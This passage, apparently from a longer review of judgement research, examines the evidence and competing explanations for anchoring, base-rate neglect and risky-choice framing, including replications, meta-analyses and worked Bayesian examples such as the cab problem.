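estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own guess

Subtracting the estimate after a low anchor from the estimate after a high one cancels out the person's own guess and leaves w times the distance between the anchors, so the anchoring index equals w. With w at 0.62, the formula predicts estimates of about 350 miles after the anchor of 70 and 1,550 after the anchor of 2,000, fairly close to the actual medians of 300 and 1,500.

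This could describe a person who treats the anchor as advice and gives it a weight of 62%, or one who starts at the anchor, moves 38% of the way towards 800 miles, and stops. Both explanations make the same predictions. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something that should affect the estimate under only one of them.

### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. Nicholas Epley and Gilovich later proposed that a person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer and, if it isn't, keeps moving away from it and checking again until a value seems plausible. Since a range of values seems plausible, people stop at the end nearest the anchor, which is the bottom if they started low and the top if they started high.

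The adjustment account at first covered only anchors that people come up with themselves. For instance, people asked at what temperature vodka freezes may start from 0°C, where water freezes, and go down. Psychologists have since extended the account to numbers that an experimenter provides. People can report a series of steps when experimenters ask for them, which is some direct evidence of adjustment, but having to report steps may lead people to take ones they otherwise wouldn't.

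If people adjust away from an anchor step by step, those with less time should stop nearer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants.

In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints that were half or double the true length. Half of them had about two minutes for the whole list of 30 rivers, although the analysis used only the first six. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by 1,629 km under time pressure and by 1,507 km without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the fourth study, 368 people answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, some with a limit of seven seconds. Those with the limit took about four seconds on average, compared with ten for the others. Anchoring was strong in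 both groups and no stronger under time pressure.

The other two studies used unusual response formats, and neither showed the usual anchoring effect. In the second, 290 people estimated distances between European cities by clicking on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 km. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the average estimate by about 56 km, the reverse of the usual effect. In the third, 60 people saw a grid of the letters b and d for two seconds and chose between the correct count of b's and a count closer to the anchor, which was given in a hint such as "more than 15". The hint did not make them significantly more likely to choose the count closer to the anchor.

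Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current adjustment model is wrong and that anchoring is closely tied to its original paradigm. The second conclusion affects what "anchoring" means, but the evidence for it is weaker than it may look. The letter study had 60 participants instead of the planned 100, and its averages leaned in the usual direction.

The distance study may also have found a reversed effect simply because participants who didn't know the distance clicked near the middle of the range the hint allowed. For two cities 411 km apart, the low hint amounted to "more than 247 km". The line ended at 1,300 km, so the middle of the allowed range was about 770 km. The high hint was "less than 575 km", which put the middle at about 290 km. Participants did give estimates of more than 600 km after the low hint and less than 460 km after the high one. If this explanation is right, they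 took the hints literally, which participants in Many Labs 1 apparently did not, and the visible end of the scale might have encouraged them to do so.

The case against adjustment therefore rests mainly on the first and fourth studies, because time pressure can hardly strengthen an effect that isn't there. These studies rule out a large influence of time but not a small one. In the metastudy, cognitive load increased anchoring, which is consistent with adjustment. Röseler and colleagues want to keep a form of the theory in which people can move back towards the anchor as well as away from it. That would account for the results, but allowing movement in both directions also makes the theory harder to refute.

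Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons raise a different objection in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*. In one of their experiments, 1,165 people predicted the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction, such as 206. The last digit of each person's phone number, plus six, limited how far their answer could be from the expert's. People with a limit of 6 points answered at least 6 points away from the expert's prediction 44% of the time, compared with 57% for people with a limit of 15.

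If people stopped at the first plausible value, how much further they could have gone should not affect their answers. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people avoid answers that feel extreme, and that moving 6 points feels more extreme when 6 is the maximum. The result is more convincing because the payment scheme gave people with a limit of 6 an extra reason to move the full 6 points. They earned a bonus for coming as close to the true score as their limit allowed, so an answer at the limit would also earn the bonus if the true score was further out. The result shows that something other than stopping too soon can keep estimates near an anchor, but not how much this contributes to the wheel-of-fortune effect, because ordinary anchoring questions set no such limit.

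### Changing what comes to mind, or what numbers mean

The theory of selective accessibility, which Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack developed in the 1990s, explains anchoring by what people recall. On this account, a person asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles considers the possibility that it is about that long, and thinks of facts that would fit, such as how many states it runs through. These facts are still fresh in mind when the person makes an estimate, and they push it up. A low anchor brings to mind facts that fit a shorter river.

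The selective accessibility theory was for years a leading explanation of anchors that an experimenter supplies. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its main pieces of evidence, and Štěpán Bahník reported in 2021 that anchors do not activate examples associated with their value. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified. That may be too strong, since facts could still come to mind in kinds of tasks that these studies didn't test. Still, the theory has lost much of its distinctive support, and the metastudy's results fit adjustment better.

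Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that anchors change how people use the response scale without changing their beliefs about the object. For example, a person may have a fair idea of how heavy a giraffe is and normally express it as 1,000 pounds. After they think about something that weighs 15 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems enormous, so they pick a smaller number for the same giraffe.

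If so, the bias arises when people translate an impression into a number, and it should weaken when the anchor and the answer are on different scales. The meta-analysis found weaker effects when the two measured different dimensions, though other theories could also predict this.

Scale distortion might also have explained the basketball results, because a person with a limit of 15 could have taken the far end of the permitted range as a second anchor. Lewis and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which all 1,186 participants saw the same row of numbers, up to 14 points either side of the expert's prediction. Only the buttons beneath the numbers differed, depending on how far from the prediction each person was allowed to go. A tighter limit still kept people closer to the expert's prediction. Scale distortion can't easily account for that result, though it may still contribute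 to anchoring.

### Taking the number as a hint

A simpler explanation is that people are influenced by the anchor because they think it is informative. When an experimenter asks whether Everest is higher than 45,500 feet, participants might assume the figure was chosen for a reason. This conversational inference would be sensible in many everyday situations.

A hint should count for more when its source is better and when the listener knows less. The evidence broadly supports both predictions. Less diagnostic anchors had less influence in the metastudy. In a 2013 study by Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz, which Yoon and colleagues describe, a precise price such as $29.75 influenced estimates more than a round $30 when the price came from a relevant source such as a large shop, but not when a computer chose it at random. The lowest index in Many Labs 1 was for the distance from San Francisco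 to New York, which Americans probably know better than the number of births per day. The project's organisers also thought that differences in knowledge might explain why anchoring varied between their samples.

Random anchors are hard for this theory to explain, because people can learn nothing about the answer from a wheel of fortune or their own phone number. Random numbers have a smaller effect on average, as the theory predicts, but they have had clear effects in some careful experiments. Chapman and Johnson's experiments provide a more direct test. If anchoring came from treating social security digits as information, the effect should have been concentrated among participants who said the digits were informative. Those participants showed a stronger effect in one experiment but not in the other. Inference from the question probably explains a good part of anchoring in the standard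 task, where participants aren't told where the number came from, but much less of it when they know the number is arbitrary.

### Noise

Noise accounts of anchoring start with people's uncertainty about the answer. A person who has no idea how many babies are born each day could find 5,000 and 25,000 equally acceptable, and might give either on different days. When many answers seem acceptable, a slight pull can move an estimate a long way, whereas a person who knows the answer to within 10% cannot move far without saying something they believe is false.

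This explains why knowledge protects against anchoring, and the metastudy's results are consistent with it. But random variation in answers would only make both groups' estimates more scattered. It would not make the high-anchor group's estimates higher. Lee and Morewedge found in a series of experiments that noise amplified the effect of relevant anchors but did not produce anchoring by itself. So noise helps to predict the size of an anchoring effect, but some other process must cause it.

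### What the label covers

None of these processes accounts for all the results, and there is no reason to expect one to. Participants in Many Labs 1 had a true statement to interpret, while Ariely's students had just said yes or no to a price. These situations give people different reasons to answer near a number, and several reasons can operate at once.

The term "anchoring" reliably describes a result across a fairly wide range of conditions. When people compare an unfamiliar quantity with a number and then write down their own estimate, the estimate is usually closer to that number than it would otherwise have been, often by a large amount. The effect holds across topics, countries and laboratories. It can't confidently be extended to numbers that people merely happen to see, and it may not hold when people answer by clicking on a line or choosing between two options.

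Even a large shift in an estimate may not change what people do. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found large anchoring effects when doctors and patients judged medical risks, and making the doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce the bias. But the treatments they chose were no different after a high anchor than after a low one. A higher estimate of a risk will change a doctor's choice only if it crosses the level at which a different treatment seems better. If the illness is dangerous and the treatment fairly safe, both the low and the high estimate may already be above that level.

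## Base-rate neglect: why the same problem yields opposite errors

Anchoring nearly always moves estimates towards the anchor, but with base rates psychologists have found errors in both directions. In the 1960s they concluded that people stick too closely to base rates when new evidence comes in. By about 1980 the standard view was that people hardly use base rates. The experiments behind the two conclusions used the same benchmark and, in one case, nearly the same task.

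### Bayes' rule and the cab problem

The benchmark is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman's cab problem is a well-known exercise in applying it. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a cab causes an accident at night and drives off. A witness says the cab was blue, and a test in similar light shows that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

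P(blue | "blue") = P("blue" | blue) × P(blue) ÷ P("blue")

P(blue) is the base rate, 0.15. P("blue" | blue) is the chance that the witness says "blue" when the cab is blue, 0.80. The witness can say "blue" correctly, about a blue cab (0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12), or wrongly, about a green one (0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17). P("blue") is therefore 0.29, and the probability that the cab was blue, given the testimony, is 0.12 ÷ 0.29, or about 41%. The cab was probably green, even though the witness is fairly reliable. People most often answer 80%, which is just the witness's accuracy.

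The calculation is easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Out of 100 cabs, 15 are blue, and the witness would call 12 of those blue. Of the 85 green cabs, the witness would call 17 blue. The witness would therefore call 29 cabs blue, of which 12 are actually blue.

Bayes' rule can also be written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For this witness it is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. Multiplying the starting odds of blue, 15 to 85, by 4 gives 60 to 85, which is again a probability of 41%.

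The 41% benchmark, like the one for the engineers and lawyers, depends on assumptions as well as arithmetic. Michael Birnbaum pointed out in 1983 that a witness who knows that most cabs are green might demand a clearer view before saying "blue". Such a witness would seldom mistake a green cab for a blue one, so the correct answer would be well above 41%.

### Chips from a bag, and cards on paper

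The psychologist Ward Edwards ran an experiment with two bags of 100 poker chips. One held 70 red and 30 blue chips, and the other held 30 red and 70 blue. A coin toss selected a bag. The participant then saw 12 chips from it, one at a time, and after each chip gave a new probability that the bag was the mostly red one. After the last chip, the experimenter revealed which bag it was and began another round.

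Each red chip multiplies the odds of the red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of reds and blues matters. With eight reds and four blues, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. In Edwards's 1968 example, people typically answered between 70% and 80%. They moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough, which Edwards called conservatism.

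Amos Tversky learned of this research as a postdoctoral fellow in Edwards's laboratory. When he described it to a seminar in Jerusalem, Kahneman didn't believe it. In 1972 the two published a version of the task that fitted on a sheet of paper. It described two decks of cards with different proportions of two symbols, and a sample already drawn from one of them. Participants read everything at once and gave one probability. Ten groups, typically of about 56 people, each received a different version.

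The versions tested whether people respond to the difference between the two counts, as Bayes' rule requires, or to their ratio. If two-thirds of one deck is marked X and two-thirds of the other is marked O, a sample of four X's and two O's makes the X deck 80% likely, and a sample of eight X's and four O's makes it 94% likely. Someone who judges by how closely the sample resembles the deck sees a two-to-one ratio both times and gives the same answer. Kahneman and Tversky found that estimates followed the ratio, and concluded that people evaluating evidence don't apply Bayes' rule at all, even conservatively.

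The engineer problem, with its personality sketches, came a year later. People who read that 70 of the 100 men were engineers gave estimates only 5 percentage points higher on average than people who read that 30 were. One sketch, of a man called Dick, was written to contain nothing that distinguished an engineer from a lawyer, and the median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) explained such results by representativeness in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, an early report of this research.

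### One person can make both errors

Edwards measured something different from what Kahneman and Tversky measured, although their conclusions sound incompatible. In the chip task and its card version, the two possibilities were equally likely at the start. Those experiments can therefore show that people respond wrongly to evidence, but not how much weight people give to an uneven base rate.

The economist David Grether separated the two errors in 1980, using a formula with a weight for each part of Bayes' rule:

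odds after the evidence = (odds before)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ

Bayes' rule is the case where a and b are both 1. Base-rate neglect means that a is below 1, and conservatism, in the sense of responding too little to evidence, means that b is below 1. Nothing prevents both from being true of the same person. Suppose that someone has a = b = ½:

| Problem | Correct answer | This person's answer | What it looks like |
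|---|---|---|---|
| Eight red chips, four blue | 97% | 84% | Conservatism |
| Dick, with 70 or 30 engineers | 40-point gap | 21-point gap | Base-rate neglect |
| The cab | 41% | 46% | Near enough right |

In the chip problem, the weight on the base rate has no effect because the prior odds are 1 to 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. In Dick's case, the weight on evidence has no effect because the sketch is uninformative. In the cab problem, the two errors nearly cancel out. An experimenter who used only one of these tasks would get a clear result but would be misled about how the person weighs base rates and evidence.

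Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of experiments on probabilistic reasoning found that both weights were below 1 on average. This finding removes much of the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't explain why people answer as they do, and the weights vary considerably between tasks.

### What else changed

Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, argue that the change of view followed a change in how psychologists ran experiments. They coded the methods of 604 experiments. They first compared the studies covered by a favourable 1967 review, which likened the mind to an "intuitive statistician", with the 30 experiments in Kahneman and Tversky's four founding papers.

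| | Studies in the 1967 review | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Practice | 40% | 7% |
| Physical materials, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Questions about people, not objects | 3% | 78% |
| Median answers per participant | 77.5 | 3 |

The written format spread, and later experiments on Bayesian reasoning collected a median of seven answers per participant and rarely gave feedback. The format was cheap because it needed no laboratory or chips, and the results attracted attention. In *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, Morais and Hertwig mention an analysis of articles from 1972 to 1981 which found that reports of poor reasoning were almost six times as likely to be cited as reports of good reasoning. Maya Bar-Hillel called the base-rate fallacy an established fact in 1980, having earlier dismissed conservatism as "a fluke of the paradigm".

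A review like this can show that methods and conclusions changed together, and it can make some rival explanations less likely. For example, the two groups of studies paid participants about equally often, so payment probably doesn't explain the different conclusions. But feedback, practice, materials and subject matter all changed at once, so a review can't show which of them mattered. Accuracy can't be compared directly either, because Edwards plotted hundreds of judgements for each of a few people, while Kahneman and Tversky reported one median for each group, as Lejarraga and Hertwig acknowledge.

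Edwards's results also count against the idea that experience made the earlier participants better. His participants had feedback and plenty of practice, and they were still conservative. They also learned the base rate and the contents of the bags from a description, and only the chips came one at a time. The change of method may well explain why psychologists stopped seeing people as approximately Bayesian, but it explains less well why the error seemed to change direction.

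### Letting people see the draw

Experimenters have to change features one at a time to find out which ones matter. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, started with the assumption behind the engineer benchmark, that the sketch was picked at random. Kahneman and Tversky's participants were told this only in a phrase in the instructions, and it was untrue, since the researchers had written the sketches to fit stereotypes.

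Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave 97 German students six sketches, four of them descriptions of real people. Half of the students read the original instructions. The others watched the experimenter put ten folded sheets into an urn, three or seven of them marked E for engineer, and drew one themselves. (There was a trick here too. Every sheet in an urn carried the same sketch, so that everyone would judge all six.)

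With the written instructions, students in the 70-engineer group gave answers 9.8 points higher on average than students in the 30-engineer group. When students drew the sheets themselves, the gap was 17.3 points. By the researchers' calculation, Bayes' rule required a gap of roughly 27 or 28 points. Seeing the draw therefore raised the gap from about a third of the Bayesian figure to nearly two-thirds. Gigerenzer (1991) wrote in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that this procedure had made base-rate neglect disappear, but the figures show only a reduction.

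Even with the written instructions, the gap was about twice what Kahneman and Tversky found. One likely reason is that the real descriptions were less stereotyped. If a sketch fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, Bayes' rule gives an 80% chance that the person is an engineer with 70 engineers in the pool and 43% with 30, a gap of 37 points. If the sketch fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the answers are 99% and 93%, so a perfect reasoner would show a gap of only 6 points, close to the zero gap of someone who ignored the base rates entirely.

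This can't explain the result for Dick, whose sketch fitted both professions. For him, the gap was about 1 point with written instructions and 18 when students saw the draw. But other experimenters who used only written instructions had found gaps for Dick ranging from zero to 31 points. Gigerenzer noticed that the gap was larger when more participants read Dick's sketch first. Reading a few stereotyped sketches beforehand may teach people that the task is about personality, so they look for it in Dick's sketch too. The pattern is suggestive, but only eight students with written instructions in Gigerenzer's own experiment read about Dick first.

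The same students used base rates correctly when they had no other information. When asked about a person drawn at random, with no sketch, those who had read the written instructions gave average answers of 28% and 69%, almost exactly the proportions in the pool.

### A problem people already know

In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues replaced the professions with German league football. Students read that a team had won, say, 10 of its 34 games in a season, and that in one randomly chosen game it was a goal ahead at half-time. They estimated the probability that the team won that game. The team's record is the base rate, and the half-time score is the evidence.

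Each of 48 students saw four different base rates and three kinds of half-time score. The median answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives if the students believed that a one-goal lead was twice as common in games a team wins as in other games. For a team with 10 wins, that gives odds of winning of 20 to 24, or a 45% chance. The base rates moved the answers by as much as 45 points. No student ignored them, and the individual answers showed no sign that the medians came from a mixture of students who used only the record and students who used only the score.

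The difference seems to have come more from the content of the problem than from varying the base rate within each person. Another 144 students saw only one base rate each, and they used it too. In the engineer problem, the same laboratory found that varying the base rate within each person made practically no difference. Football supporters are used to combining a team's record with the current score, whereas people who guess a stranger's profession rarely start from a known pool.

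However, the ratio of 2 came from the students' own answers. Gigerenzer and his colleagues calculated from the 306 games of a real season that the true ratio for a one-goal lead was about 3, which would raise the answer for the team with 10 wins from 45% to 56%. A one-goal deficit was also more informative than the students thought. Their judgements were coherent and used the base rate properly, but judged against real football, the students under-reacted to the score and so were conservative in Edwards's sense.

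### Counting cases

Changing percentages to counts has had the largest effects. In the standard example, a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. A doctor who tests 1,000 people can expect about one true positive and 50 false ones, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. When researchers gave this problem to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School, only 18% gave that answer, and almost half said 95%.

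Gigerenzer reports that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave Stanford students the same problem. Only 12% solved it in the original wording, compared with 76% in a version with counts. When students also marked the sick and the positive cases on a grid of 100 squares, 23 out of 25 solved it. The new wording also supplied facts that the original left out, including that the test never misses a case and that the people were picked by lottery. Results from Cosmides and Tooby's other versions indicate that most of the improvement came from the counts.

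In a 1995 study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested natural frequencies on 15 problems. Participants gave Bayesian answers 16% of the time with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. In a 2017 meta-analysis of later research, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower rates, about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. The improvement is large in relative terms, but about three people in four still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies in a typical experiment. Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss found in 2018 that this is partly because people turn the frequencies back into probabilities and then get stuck.

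Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby argue that minds evolved to handle frequencies, since people meet events one by one and not as percentages. Others think counts help because they show how the groups fit inside one another, and there is good evidence for this. Girotto and Gonzalez showed in 2001 that people also do well when a problem gives "chances" for a single person, if the chances are divided up in the same nested way. Frequencies help little when each one is expressed separately, for instance as 80 out of 100 blue cabs and 20 out of 100 green ones, because the reader still has to bring in the base rate.

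With natural frequencies, the figures 12 and 17 already reflect how many cabs of each colour there are. A person can divide 12 by 29 without considering base rates or knowing a rule for combining them with evidence. Success on this version therefore shows that people can answer the question, but it is weaker evidence that they understand why 80% is wrong.

### Learning from cases

Researchers can also show people individual cases instead of a summary. In a 2017 experiment by Bonnie Armstrong and Julia Spaniol, 80 younger and 80 older adults learned about medical screening tests from either a passage of statistics or a slideshow of individual patients. Errors were about five times as large after the passage. Lejarraga and Hertwig also describe an experiment in which adults gave the correct probability 18% of the time from a description and 79% of the time from experience. Because the researchers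 chose the format in both studies, the results are good evidence that format affects accuracy. A survey of old methods can't provide this kind of causal evidence.

Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, connect this with research on infants. Babies under a year old look longer at a box of mostly white balls if someone has just drawn mostly red ones from it, as though the sample surprised them. On this view, adults keep the ability that babies have but seem to lack it because psychologists test them with word problems instead of balls. Schulze and Hertwig call this difference between description and experience a key factor, but not the only one. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since noticing that a sample is odd demands much less than estimating the probability of a diagnosis.

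A slideshow of patients has the same advantage as natural frequencies, because someone who remembers the patients with positive tests can recall how many of them were ill. But a person who sees only 20 patients may never see a case of a rare disease, and will then underestimate how common it is.

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, found that feedback after each judgement often doesn't eliminate base-rate neglect. Their participants faced the same updating problem repeatedly and saw the outcome each time. Most began by neglecting the base rate. The researchers compared them with a control group who weren't given the statistics, and so had no ready-made wrong calculation to rely on. Participants who had the statistics learned slowly and only partially, even over 200 rounds. Esponda and colleagues suggest that a wrong but plausible method makes people confident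 in their first answer, and that they then pay little attention to the outcomes.

The neglect disappeared when the experimenters summarised the accumulated outcomes in a way that clearly contradicted participants' beliefs. What people learned did not reliably carry over to new problems. In *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023), participants learned from feedback to raise their estimate after a positive signal and lower it after a negative one. Only half of those who learned this rule still followed it when the numbers changed.

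These results fit the slideshow studies better than they first appear to. People who see cases before they have a theory can get the answer directly from them, but those who start with percentages and a method may see the same cases and hardly use them. Their neglect of base rates looks a lot like a stable error, though a table of past outcomes can remove it.

### Which number catches the eye

All of this could be true even if most people are not partly Bayesian. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2026) found in *How People Use Statistics* that answers to standard probability problems cluster at several separate values. In problems like the cab problem, people tend to use either the base rate or the reliability of the evidence, and rarely both.

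That makes averages hard to interpret. If 40% of participants answer 80% to the cab problem and the other 60% answer 15%, the average is 41%, which matches the Bayesian answer even though nobody combined the base rate with the witness's accuracy. If the proportions are reversed, the average is 54%, which looks like mild neglect of the base rate by everyone. Grether's weights have the same weakness when researchers estimate them from group averages.

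Bordalo and colleagues attribute the clusters to attention. A person represents a problem by its most noticeable features and uses only the statistics that belong to them. Which features stand out depends on the wording, and partly on the person's past experience and on chance. When Bordalo and colleagues changed how prominent particular features were, both the answers and what people attended to shifted as predicted, even when the change was irrelevant to the correct answer. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, likewise question the habit of treating a problem's story and particular numbers as interchangeable.

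An attention account explains the engineer problem well. A sketch full of hobbies draws attention to personality, while pulling a sheet from an urn draws attention to the pool it came from. But "salient" could become as flexible a term as "representative" if experimenters decide afterwards what must have caught people's attention. Bordalo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring attention as well as answers.

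The strength of the evidence matters too. Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, as if they treated most evidence as moderately strong. Twelve chips from a 70–30 bag are usually strong evidence, so this pattern would predict conservatism. Cuimin Ba, Aislinn Bohren and Alex Imas found more over-reaction when people had many possible states of the world to consider, and Edwards's participants had only two bags to consider. Random error in people's answers may also produce some of both patterns.

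### What is left when the format changes

The original results have held up in later experiments. A preregistered replication with 623 online participants reproduced the results of eight of the nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper, although that paper is mostly about sample size and what random sequences look like. The evidence on the 1973 paper is thinner. *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions* (Chan and Feldman, 2024) describes a plan to repeat the 1973 paper's seven studies with about 1,300 Americans, and uses simulated data to show how the results would be reported. The best direct check on the engineer problem is the written condition in Gigerenzer's 1988 experiment, where the base rate again had much less influence than Bayes' rule requires.

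Complete neglect is much harder to find than partial neglect. In both conditions of that experiment, all six sketches received higher average ratings when the pool contained more engineers. Partial neglect recurs when people read a base rate as a percentage, read something specific about the case, and give a single probability. It shrinks when they watch the sampling or encounter the cases directly, and it did not appear in the football problem.

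Under-reaction to strong evidence appeared in more varied conditions than the opposite error did. It occurred with real chips and feedback, and among students who used football records almost perfectly. If either error is general, it is more likely to be this one, although people over-react when the evidence is weak.

Difficulty with the calculation is more persistent than either of them. Most people get the answer wrong even when the problem uses natural frequencies, and not always because they ignore the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that some participants gave the share of all cases that are both true and detected, which for the cabs would be 12 out of 100. That answer uses the base rate but leaves out the false alarms, so "base-rate neglect" doesn't describe every wrong answer.

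Knowing how someone learned the base rate helps predict what they will do. A doctor who reads a disease's prevalence in a leaflet is in much the same position as the staff at Harvard Medical School. In a 1981 study that Lejarraga and Hertwig describe, physicians had learned from their own patients how rare pneumonia was, and they relied heavily on that knowledge when they made a diagnosis.

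## Framing: whether equivalent wordings are equivalent

Researchers reworded base-rate problems to see whether an error would shrink. Framing experiments test the effect of the rewording itself, so they are fair only if both versions tell people the same thing.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. One group (152 students) chose between programmes A and B, and a second group (155 students) chose between C and D.

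| Frame | Programme | Expected saved | Expected deaths | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A: 200 people will be saved | 200 | 400 | 72% |
| Gain | B: 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 1/3 × 600 = 200 | 400 | 28% |
| Loss | C: 400 people will die | 200 | 400 | 22% |
| Loss | D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 200 | 2/3 × 600 = 400 | 78% |

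All four options have the same expected number of survivors. A and C also seem to be the same programme, and B and D the same gamble. It is reasonable to prefer either certainty or a chance to save everybody, but to be consistent, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Yet 72% chose A over B, and only 22% chose C over D. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explained it with prospect theory, in which people tend to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and accept it when outcomes look like losses.

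### How large the effect is

The framing effect has replicated very well, though at a smaller size. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the Many Labs 1 paper, reports an average d of 0.60, about half the original 1.13. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples and significantly reversed in none.

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) compiles the other estimates. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies gave an average d of 0.31, with no correction for publication bias. A larger analysis twenty years later, which did correct for it, gave 0.52. Because corrections normally lower an estimate, Kühberger takes the rise to mean that framing research has no publication bias. That seems too strong, because the two analyses covered different sets of studies. Better evidence comes from projects large enough to estimate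 the effect without a meta-analysis, such as Many Labs 1 and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, where the effect was 0.61 on a closely related measure.

In studies that stay close to the original problem, 63% of people on average choose the sure gain and 41% choose the sure loss, a gap of 22 percentage points. This is less than half the gap in 1981. Michael DeKay and three colleagues found a similar gap, about 26 points, in a 2022 metastudy. They varied the size of the stakes, the probabilities, the layout, and whether people, animals, crops or money were at risk, and the effect held across almost all of these changes.

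Using real money changes framing effects less than one might expect. To create a loss frame without taking participants' own money, experimenters first give them a sum and then let them lose some of it. Kühberger and two colleagues did this and found the usual pattern with both real and hypothetical payoffs, except when the amounts were small, when people gambled regardless of the frame.

Framing studies repeatedly find a shift in choices, but not always a reversal. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave the standard version to Americans recruited to resemble the adult population. In the gain frame, 76% chose the sure option, compared with 52% in the loss frame. Most researchers would call this a framing effect because the two groups differ. But prospect theory, as usually applied to this problem, predicts that most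 people will gamble in the loss frame, and a majority here still chose the sure option.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

None of these replications settles whether A and C mean the same thing. In ordinary speech, people often use a number to mean "at least that many". Someone who says "I have twenty dollars" when asked to lend twenty may well have thirty. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many participants read the sure options this way, as "at least 200 people will be saved" and "at least 400 people will die".

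Suppose a reader of programme A thinks that x of the other 400 people might also survive, and a reader of programme C thinks that y of the other 200 might also die. The expected numbers saved are then:

A: 200 + x
B and D: 200
C: 200 − y

The gambles still save 200 people on average, because their descriptions account for all 600 people in every outcome. If x and y are both 100, A saves 300 people and C saves 100. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should then choose A in the gain frame and D in the loss frame, as most of the students did. These choices are consistent, because A and C are no longer the same programme. The same holds for any x and y above zero.

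In the original problem, participants were told to assume that the figures were "exact scientific estimates", which counts against this reading. But people may have skimmed past that phrase, or taken it to describe the quality of the science, so Mandel tested the reading directly.

In one of his experiments, the original wording led 58% of participants to choose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. When he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. In another experiment, which used a scenario with 600 people at risk in a war zone, he asked participants afterwards how they had understood the number. About 64% had read it as "at least". The framing effect appeared among those participants but not among those who had read the number as exact.

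Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, responded to an early version of this work by repeating the first experiment online with about 98 people in each group, compared with Mandel's 38 or so. They found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly", both in people's choices and in how strongly they preferred one option. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also been running the problem in class every year with "exactly" in the text. Over two years, 63% of his 250 students chose the sure gain and 25% chose the sure loss.

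Chance alone could explain the disagreement. With 38 people per group, Mandel's gap of 16 points has a standard error of about 11, so it is compatible with anything from no effect to a gap of 38 points, the same as in Simonsohn's classes. The fall from 32 points to 16 was not statistically significant either.

Mandel's war-zone experiment is harder to dismiss, but he did not assign the readings at random. People who had just chosen the sure gain might have said "at least" to justify their choice, and people who read numbers literally may also be more consistent for other reasons. The "at least" reading is evidently common and probably contributes to the effect, but it can't be the whole cause if the effect stays strong when the wording rules that reading out.

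### Stating the missing half

Adding "exactly" does not remove a second asymmetry. The description of programme A mentions only the people who live, and that of programme C only the people who die, while the descriptions of the gambles mention both. A person could read every number as exact and still find A attractive because its description mentions no deaths.

Several researchers had stated both outcomes of the sure option, for example "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", and most reported that the framing effect vanished. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, varied the descriptions of both the sure and the risky option. Each description could mention only the option's good side, only its bad side, or both, which made nine versions in each frame and 81 ways to pair a gain version with a loss version.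 They tested all 81 pairs on 906 people online and 521 students.

DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 people. Each person made four choices in a single frame, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table restates four of the pairings using the familiar 600 lives. In the first two rows, the description of the gamble includes both outcomes.

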